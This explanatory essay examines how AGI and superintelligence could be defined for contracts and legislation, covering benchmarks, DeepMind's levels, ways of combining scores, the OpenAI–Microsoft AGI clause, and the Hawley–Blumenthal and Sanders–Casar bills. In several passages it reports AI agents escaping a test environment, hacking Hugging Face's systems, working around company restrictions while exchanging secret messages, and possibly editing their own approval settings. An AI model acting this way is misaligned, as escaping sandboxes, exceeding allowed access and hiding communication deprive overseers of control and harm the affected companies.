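In the same month, Hendrycks and three others who worked on the ten-ability score also helped to produce a very different measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for pay, in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The evaluators agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

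The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while GPT-5 had just scored 57% on the ten-ability test. Depending on which measure a regulator used, they could have concluded that AI was halfway to human level or very far from it.

The gap arises because the index tests things that the ten-ability score leaves out. An agent has to combine its abilities over a whole project, without help, and deliver work of professional quality. The index compares it with many specialists rather than one well-educated adult, and no individual freelancer could do all 240 projects. The index therefore measures intelligence, generality and some autonomy together. It does not cover physical work or projects that need conversation with a client, and its success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. A low score could come from weak visual perception, memory or taste, and the ten-ability profile would help to distinguish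 these causes.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. On 240 projects, that is 99 successes, up from about six. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. If a law passed in October 2025 had set its threshold at 20%, eight times the best result at the time, three models would have exceeded it by November 2026.

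The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles became outdated even faster. When the test came out in spring 2026, top models scored below 1%, and its makers said it would warn when true AGI arrived, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored over 60% even with the neutral scaffold. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize now cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. A scientist can respond by writing a harder test, but a regulator who did so each time a model passed would be moving the legal threshold, and developers could fairly object that nobody had told them in advance what the law required.

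## Where to draw the line and who decides: DeepMind's levels and the OpenAI contract

Even if a regulator could measure autonomy, generality and intelligence accurately, someone would still have to choose a passing mark for each, decide what to do about a system that passes two and fails the third, and settle disputes over the results. Researchers at Google DeepMind worked on the passing marks in 2023 by proposing a scale of levels for AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had to consider who would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, because for several years a lot of money depended on the answer.

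### A grid of performance and generality

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and the grid has only two columns for it, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
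|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1971 program built from simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

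The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. This matters a lot for rare skills. If one adult in a hundred can do organic chemistry, a system as good as the median chemist outperforms 99.5% of all adults but reaches only level 2.

A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues call a general system at level 5 "artificial superintelligence" and use "AGI" in the name of every other general system on the grid. Under this naming, ChatGPT was already an "Emerging AGI" in 2023. They think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions best, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher.

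Aguirre's two thresholds also fall on different levels. The one in the appendix is roughly level 3, and the one in the essay's opening summary is at least level 4.

Morris and colleagues have since renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", a term they take from a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues. In 2026 Aguilera Briones still used the levels as the main example of a definition that grades systems instead of setting a single threshold.

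### Autonomy on a separate scale

Aguirre makes autonomy part of AGI, but Morris and colleagues put it on a scale of its own. The scale runs from no AI at all, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. (The roles belong to the AI here. On the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the "consultant" is the user.)

Their reason is that capability makes autonomy possible but doesn't determine it. A company could build an AGI and let it act only when asked, or give it a lot of freedom in one job and very little in another. Morris and colleagues also want to judge a system by what it could do rather than by what people have deployed it to do, because deployment depends on law, ethics and social acceptance as well as ability.

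This makes the classification easier to apply before release, since evaluators can rate a model's performance and generality without knowing how customers will use it. The drawback is that a system can be an AGI even if it only answers questions, whereas Aguirre's definition excludes such systems.

The top level of the autonomy scale would also work poorly for a safety regulator. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent can do what people want without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. An agent that does something harmful while running unsupervised doesn't fit that description. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A safety regulator has to count that as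 high autonomy, even if the models failed to ask for permission when they should have.

### How many tasks are "most"

To earn a level, a general system must reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues provide no list of tasks and hesitate to name a percentage. They suggest that passing a majority of a good benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but they also expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. This leaves it unclear whether a system that passes 51% of the tasks would qualify or whether it would need something closer to 95%.

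A hypothetical system could rank in the 99th percentile of skilled adults at writing, the 95th at programming, the 90th at mathematics, the 60th at law and the 20th at reading diagrams. If it must meet a level's standard on 60% of tasks, it is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on three of the five. If it must do so on 80%, it is only Competent. At 100%, its poor reading of diagrams makes it Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

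The list of tasks matters as much as the percentage. If someone splits diagrams into charts and maps, and the system is at the 20th percentile on both, there are now six tasks. A 60% rule then requires four passes, so the system falls from Expert to Competent even though it hasn't changed. The European Commission had the same problem when it considered counting tasks.

Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They suggest that this may depend on the task, and that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. That is sensible for cars, but a skilled adult doing office work in 2026 may have an AI agent too, and a new model would then have to outperform a person using the previous model.

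Their rule for showing that a system is *not* an AGI is much simpler, because it only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Researchers might welcome this as a check on hype, but it would appeal even more to a developer who wants to avoid regulation, since most systems have a few such gaps.

### Three ways to combine three scores

Suppose evaluators have settled all this and can score autonomy, generality and intelligence from 0 to 1. They still need a rule for turning three scores into one verdict. Three common rules are:

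- the mean, which adds the scores and divides by three
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root
- the minimum, which uses only the lowest score

| Invented system | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adviser | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All-rounder | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
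| Pure oracle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

With a passing mark of 0.70, the adviser is an AGI by the mean but not by the other two rules. If the mark drops to 0.60, it also passes by the geometric mean. The ranking of the systems also depends on the rule, because the adviser scores higher than the all-rounder on the mean but lower on the geometric mean.

Taking the mean lets a high score make up for a low one. The ten-ability score works this way, which is how GPT-5 reached 57% despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage. Taking the minimum allows no compensation, so it is equivalent to a joint definition with the same threshold for every property. The geometric mean allows some compensation, but less than the mean. If two scores are 0.95 and the passing mark is 0.70, the third score can be as low as 0.20 under the mean and 0.38 under the geometric mean, but it must be at least 0.70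 under the minimum.

Aguirre argues that the danger comes from the combination of the three properties, which favours using the minimum or something close to it. Someone who thought that each property added its own risk would prefer the mean. The choice therefore depends on a theory of where the harm comes from and can't be settled by testing.

### Chojecki's ten-part index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a geometric mean to combine ten scores. Autonomy and generality are two of them. The others are planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with others, physical action, accuracy about the world and economic output. The formula is

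C = (x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where each x is a score from 0 to 1, each w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. Most weights are 1, but self-revision, the ability to improve itself without human help, has 1.5 and physical action 0.5. Chojecki chose this formula because it penalises lopsided systems. A zero on any weighted score makes the whole index zero.

The severity of that rule depends on where zero is. Chojecki converts each raw result r into a score with

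x = (r − L) / (U − L)

and then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. L is usually the result of a strong existing system, such as a well-tuned agent, and U is a target such as the result of an expert team. Suppose an agent's raw result for planning is 0.55 and U is 0.90. If L is 0.30, the agent scores 0.42. If the evaluators raise L to 0.55 because ordinary agents have improved, it scores zero, and so does its whole index. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish L and U and keep them fixed while they compare systems, which prevents manipulation during that period but not a sudden change at the end of it.

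The autonomy score is also flawed because it ignores whether the agent succeeds. It is the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, divided by a cap and averaged over all tasks. With a cap of 100, an agent that books a flight in 20 steps scores 0.2, while one that takes 100 steps and fails to book anything scores 1. METR's time horizon has the opposite problem, because it mixes autonomy with skill. Chojecki does recommend reporting the share of tasks completed without human help alongside the autonomy score.

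To count as an AGI under Chojecki's definition, a system must reach a separate minimum on each score, including 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 for memory and 0.60 for self-revision. The index, though it attracts attention as a single number, doesn't decide the matter. Physical action is optional. The system must also keep up its performance without human repairs when the software around it changes, and must find and adopt at least one new tool by itself. This joint definition has many more conditions than Aguirre's.

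A regulator who used the index alone could rank a system that isn't an AGI above one that is. A system that only just meets all nine required minimums has an index of about 0.8. One that scores 0.5 on generality and 1 on the other eight measures has an index of 0.93, but it isn't an AGI because it misses the minimum for generality.

### What happens when the tests are wrong

How much test errors matter depends on the rule for combining the three results. The table extends the earlier example, in which each test is wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent. It gives the chance that each rule would cover a system.

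| Properties the system really has | Joint rule (all three) | Two of three | Either-or rule (any one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Two | 8% | 83% | 99% |
| One | 1% | 17% | 92% |
| None | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

The two-of-three rule misses far fewer true AGIs than the joint rule, but it also covers 83% of systems with only two of the properties. A regulator who adopted it just to reduce errors would in practice have changed the definition of AGI.

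More accurate tests would help without changing the joint rule. The rule would catch 90% of systems with all three properties if each test were right about 96.5% of the time. Evaluators could reach that accuracy by running each test three times and taking the majority result. If a single run is right 90% of the time, the majority result is right 97% of the time, and the joint rule catches 92% of these systems. This works only if the repeated runs don't share the same fault.

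Accuracy of 90% is also optimistic for systems near the threshold. A system exactly at the threshold on all three properties has a 50% chance of passing each test, so it would pass all three one time in eight. Under the two-of-three rule, it would pass half the time. Most disputes would concern systems near the threshold, since those far from it are easy to classify.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same team would probably run all three tests on the same model with the same scaffold. A poor scaffold can lower all three results. Suppose that half of each test's 10% error rate comes from such shared faults. Then 81% of the systems with all three properties would pass under the joint rule, and 94% would pass under the two-of-three rule. If all errors were shared, 90% would pass under every rule. If errors on the three tests never coincided, 70% would pass under the joint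 rule.

Shared errors therefore make a joint rule more likely to catch AGI, but they also make false alarms more likely. If the errors are independent, a system with none of the properties wrongly passes all three tests one time in a thousand. If the errors are fully shared, perhaps because the developer trained the model on leaked questions from every test, this happens one time in ten.

A developer can also argue in court that its system isn't AGI. Suppose its lawyers have a 30% chance of persuading a judge that the system falls short on any given property, and that the three arguments are independent. Under a joint rule, which requires all three properties, the lawyers need to win only one argument, so they succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Under an either-or rule, where any one property is enough, they must win all three, which happens less than 3% of the time. They would presumably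 concentrate on autonomy, because the developer can add an approval step to a product without making the model any worse.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and under their agreement some of its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end or change once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce it too early. A company with a reason to tell a regulator that its model is not an AGI could therefore also have a reason to tell its business partner that it is.

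In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI in terms of $100 billion in profit. The contract is private, so outsiders can't check the exact wording.

Profit has advantages as a test because accountants measure it routinely, both companies already had to report it, and a judge could apply the figure without understanding neural networks. But it measures commercial success rather than what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, or lose money on a system that can do any job because of high electricity costs or a price war. The test would also give a late result, since a system has to spend years on the market before the profits add up. The figure is a reasonable way to divide money between investors, but it is of almost no use to a safety regulator.

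### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Much depended on the panel's decision at first, but much less depended on it after an amendment six months later. Microsoft (2026) published the new terms on 27 April.

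| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
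| Selling access to models through other cloud companies | Limited by Microsoft's exclusive rights until AGI | Allowed |

OpenAI's announcement of the panel doesn't define AGI or explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, how they would vote or whether the losing side could appeal. The private contract may well cover these points. If it doesn't, the panel would have had to settle every question that Morris and colleagues left open, with billions of dollars depending on the answers.

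Building contracts often leave it to an architect to certify that the work is finished, and two companies can likewise agree to accept an expert panel's judgement even when nobody can reduce it to a formula. A panel with the last word can substitute for an operational definition and make a vague one usable. But its verdict would bind only the two companies, and a second panel with different members might decide the opposite about the same model.

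The procedure also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel then verified the declaration, which protected Microsoft against a premature claim. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Microsoft, or anyone else, could ask the panel to examine a model that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI. This is sensible in a contract where a verified declaration ends payments by OpenAI. A safety law would need to let others start the review, because a developer would gain by not declaring AGI.

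For one purpose in the 2025 agreement, the companies needed a number and, like Aguirre, used computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute limits. OpenAI described these limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

### Dates in place of a definition

Under the 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a maximum sum, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". They no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, a disputed question that experts would have to judge.

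The public record doesn't establish that OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on the definition of AGI because it was unusable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The same article describes the AGI clause as gone. Aguilera Briones notes that neither company has published its reasons, and that their statements don't settle whether the panel still has any function. The companies did rewrite the clause twice in about six months, and the final version works whether or not anyone can define AGI.

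The amendment soon made a practical difference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 129 days later, on 3 September 2026. Fried reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Discussing when people would later say AGI had arrived, Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model".

Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

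If the October terms had still applied, those remarks could have started a costly dispute. OpenAI could have cited Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and Microsoft could have cited the much lower score with the neutral scaffold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials, which Microsoft could also have pointed out. According to the newsletter techtrenches.dev, OpenAI also left its own test of economic work out of those materials, even though the company's charter defines AGI by that kind of work.

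OpenAI did make one formal classification of Astra, rating it "critical" for cybersecurity under its internal safety policy. This means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold is defined by a particular harm, so evaluators know what to look for. But OpenAI still wrote the rule, applied it to its own model and chose the response.

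### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones's framework, published in 2026, rates definitions of AGI on their fitness for settling public disputes. A definition gets "high", "partial" or "low" on each of five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test.
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth that a claimant can't narrow afterwards.
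- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly what role autonomy plays.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard that a system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule keeps its meaning over time.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
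| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-ability score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones does not combine the five ratings into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to expose. This avoids having to choose between a mean and a minimum, but it gives no ranking to a legislator who has to pick one definition.

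The charter's definition is the only one in the table that combines autonomy, breadth and performance, and it is rated "partial" throughout. It loses marks because it leaves the boundary of each property unspecified, not because it requires several properties. The levels are rated "high" for autonomy, although they don't require any, because Morris and colleagues state explicitly that it belongs on a separate scale. A definition can therefore get the top rating whether it requires autonomy or excludes it, as long as an evaluator can tell which.

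Aguilera Briones didn't rate Aguirre's definition, but anyone can try applying the published rules to it. Aguirre's appendix requires success at tasks the developer never trained the system for, which is one of the two ways to earn "high" for generality. The definition is more explicit about autonomy than the charter, but a phrase like "significant human oversight" is hard to verify, so "partial" seems right. It uses a "human expert" for comparison without specifying the expert's skill or tools, which is also "partial". Testability is "partial" too. A system clearly needs all three properties, but the threshold for each is unclear. Stability is harder to rate because Aguirre leaves the detailed standards for later, and it might be "partial" or "low".

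Another evaluator could reasonably disagree with several of these ratings. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that no independent evaluators have yet checked whether they would reach the same results. At least one rating looks too generous. The ten-ability score is rated "high" for testability because psychologists have standardised such tests for a century, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give the same model different scores.

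The framework also includes an unscored audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal and who can change the rule. Before 2025, OpenAI had an interest in whether AGI was declared and, by public accounts, sole power to decide. The panel moved part of that power outside the company. Aguirre's plan would move more of it, because an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve a developer's claim to an exemption. But company consortia would help write the standards, and an audit like the one Aguilera Briones proposes would have to record that those companies pay less when the standard for AGI is harder to meet.

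## Two US bills: requiring every property or any one

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their AGI clause with dates because they were only dividing money. A legislature that wants to restrict dangerous AI still has to define which systems it means. Members of the US Congress have proposed both joint and either-or definitions. A Senate bill from September 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics together. A bill from September 2026 would ban a system that has any one of several traits.

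### Three characteristics at once

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earlier bill, S. 2938. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit," all of these characteristics:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
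- It can enable the device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can enable the device or software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

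The first characteristic is close to Aguirre's autonomy, and the second combines generality and intelligence, which is sensible because they are hard to separate. Aguirre's definition doesn't include self-modification. The standard of performance is lower than the name "superintelligence" suggests, because a system only has to match people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually refers to AI beyond AGI, which would equal human reasoning.

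A court would have to interpret words in every clause.

| Clause | Words to interpret | A likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "easily", "modified" | Does a week of further training count as easy? |
| Autonomy | "effectively", "long stretches of time", "open-ended", "broad objectives" | Does a 30-hour programming job with a fixed specification count? |
| Performance | "human", "most domains or tasks", "learning" | Which people, and who lists the domains? |
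| Self-modification | "potentially", "independently", "plausibly", "substantial and unprecedented" | Does an agent that edits its own settings count? |

The phrase "domains or tasks" in the second clause allows two different tests. Suppose an evaluator lists 100 tasks in ten domains, and 60 of them involve software. A model that beats people at all the software tasks and nothing else succeeds on most tasks but in only one domain. The clause also includes the word "learning", and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't match people at learning, however well it does elsewhere. The other side would reply that the clause requires human-level performance in most areas, and learning is only one of them.

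The third clause adds its own hedges to those in the opening, so a system could qualify if someone could modify it to potentially have a capacity that could plausibly defeat oversight. A coding agent with command-line access might already meet this standard. If a settings file on the same computer determines when the agent must ask for approval, the agent can edit that file to remove the requirement. But the clause ends with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which is far harder to establish. Those words could be a further condition to be proved, or just a description of what self-modification leads to. American courts generally try to give every word in a statute some effect, which favours the first reading.

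The phrase "can enable a device or software" is better drafting because it covers an AI that is only a component, based on what a product built on it can do. A language model can't operate for long stretches on its own, but it can enable a scaffold to do so. The developer therefore can't avoid the definition just by selling the model without tools.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

Aguirre's criterion for strong autonomy also covers what someone can easily make a system do. S. 2938 extends this idea to all three characteristics, which prevents a developer from evading the definition by leaving out one feature that customers can quickly add back.

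Some modifications are clearly easy, such as changing a setting or downloading a free scaffold, and others clearly aren't, such as training a model for another three months on thousands of chips. Fine-tuning falls in between, and its difficulty depends on who does it. Someone with the weights can retrain the model as they like, while a customer who can only send it requests over the internet is limited to the changes the developer permits. The bill doesn't specify whose abilities count. If the developer's own staff count, hardly any change short of a new training run would be difficult.

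Whether a model counts as a superintelligence under the bill can also change after its release. If someone publishes a better scaffold, a model that nobody could turn into a competent agent in January might need only an afternoon's work in June. It would then meet the bill's definition without any change to the model. A tester can prove that a modification is easy by making it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is hard, because the tester may have missed an easy method.

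A regulator could make the phrase testable by limiting the staff, time and computing power allowed. For example, testers might check whether five engineers could produce the missing characteristic within a month, with no more than 1% of the computing power used in training. The figures would be arbitrary, but two laboratories could follow the same procedure, and a developer would know in advance what the testers would try.

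A generous reading of "easily" also undermines the joint definition. A developer can add autonomy with a scaffold, and at least a basic form of self-modification by letting the system edit that scaffold. Human-level performance across most domains is then the only one of the three required characteristics that a developer can't easily add, so whether a system meets the definition would depend mostly on that characteristic.

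### Duties triggered by compute

These ambiguities would cause few lawsuits, because none of the bill's duties on developers depends on the definition of superintelligence. The duties apply to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

A company that develops such a system would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials that may include its code, training data and model weights. It couldn't deploy the system unless it complied, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so using a model only inside the company doesn't count. The company may still have to join the programme at that stage, because the bill's definition of a developer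 includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run.

The department would use the definition of superintelligence in its research, testing how close systems are to meeting it and drafting options for Congress, including possible nationalisation. A vague definition is tolerable for this purpose, because two teams that disagree about "most domains" can report both results, and no fines depend on the answer. The vagueness could cause problems later if Congress copies the wording into the permanent rules that the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend within 360 days.

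Using compute to decide which systems to test, and then tests to decide which are dangerous, is sensible. But the bill makes the compute threshold hard to update. The Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law, which is about as much work as passing a new statute. S. 2938 went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no floor debate on it.

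### A ban for any one trait

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition mentions autonomy, although carrying out a plan presumably requires some.

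The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and incident reports at the same amount of compute, rather than a pause.

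The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced the bill on 3 September with a lower threshold. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that matched people across a broad range of tasks. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release of 23 September, which describes the bill as introduced.

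| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Catastrophic ability | Disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Easy modification | Counts towards human-level performance | Not mentioned |

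The first version would probably have banned a system that performs as well as people in 80% of domains and better than people in 40%, but the second wouldn't have. The difference mattered immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement came on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as AGI. If it did, it would have been illegal under the first version on the day it went on sale.

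Press releases leave out details, so the omission of easy modification doesn't show that the sponsors dropped it. In the summary, the phrase applied only to cognitive performance, where it matters less because a model can already show that ability by answering questions. It would matter more for the catastrophic ability, because a model without tools might be able to plan an attack on a power grid but couldn't carry one out until somebody connected it to other software.

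Evaluators also cannot test the catastrophic ability directly, because they cannot let a system try to destroy humanity. They would have to test whether the system has smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers or copying itself, and judge whether together these were "sufficient". Whether they are sufficient depends partly on how well the rest of the world defends itself, so a banned system could become legal if banks and power companies improved their security.

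### Six more ways to qualify

The bill also contains a second list, which makes the higher threshold on human performance matter less than it seems to. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign, but both Schlangen and Roll Call describe the traits as grounds for a ban.

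Under S. 2938, a superintelligence must have three characteristics, including self-modification, but under this bill self-modification alone would be enough. A literal reading would cover a lot of harmless software, since many programs update their own settings, and a poker program that bluffs deceives humans. Courts would no doubt look for a narrower meaning, which they would have to supply themselves.

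With two definitions and six precursor traits, a system can qualify for the ban in eight ways. If an evaluator ran a separate test for each, and each test were wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, a system that met none of the eight criteria would be wrongly flagged by at least one test 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). At the same error rate, the joint definition in S. 2938 would wrongly cover such a system one time in a thousand. To keep false alarms below 5% across the eight tests, each would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

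The consequences of an error are also far worse under the second bill. S. 2938 uses its joint definition to guide research, while the Sanders and Casar bill uses its either-or definition to impose criminal penalties. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty." Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so an engineer who doubted whether a model had one of the traits might not be safe in going ahead. American courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly to criminal laws than to civil ones, so the phrase "could lead to" is risky for the sponsors too.

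### Whether the ban covers today's AI

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The evidence comes from the sponsors, who state in their press release of 23 September that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

This argument is strong but depends partly on what "automate" means. If a system must be able to run the whole research process, today's agents don't qualify, since OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. If automating any part of the process is enough, the bill would cover those agents and also much older software that tunes a model's settings automatically.

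The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", probably covers the leading models in any case. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether a doubling is "great". A company that argued it was not would have to explain to a jury why doubling the speed of research was only a modest change.

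The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the bill for other reasons, before its full text was out. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and supports a federal AI agency, but considers a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and expects it to leave the US behind. Marcus also calls the proposal naive about how complicated benchmarking is, and warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". That risk applies to almost any definition based on comparing AI with people, because whoever chooses the benchmark strongly influences which companies are breaking the law.

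As a better model, Marcus quotes wording that Aguirre had recently published. It would let developers keep working on narrow tools and on systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control such systems. Unlike an outright ban, this would let companies earn permission.

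Aguirre's newer wording isn't clearly a joint definition. "Greater combined" could mean that a system has more of all three properties, or that its total across the three is higher. On the second reading, a large gain in intelligence would be enough to meet the definition even if autonomy stayed the same, as it could be if an evaluator averaged three scores. "Current" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the frontier when the rule takes effect or when someone applies it. The limit would stay fixed in the first case and rise with every approved model in the second.

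### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar present the bill's effect on existing AI as intended. In the press release of 23 September, Casar promises to "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. A ban that applied only to future superintelligence couldn't halt anything immediately. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, as a critical target of the bill.

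Sanders and Casar base their argument on recent incidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case from July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while working around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release also accuses all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous.

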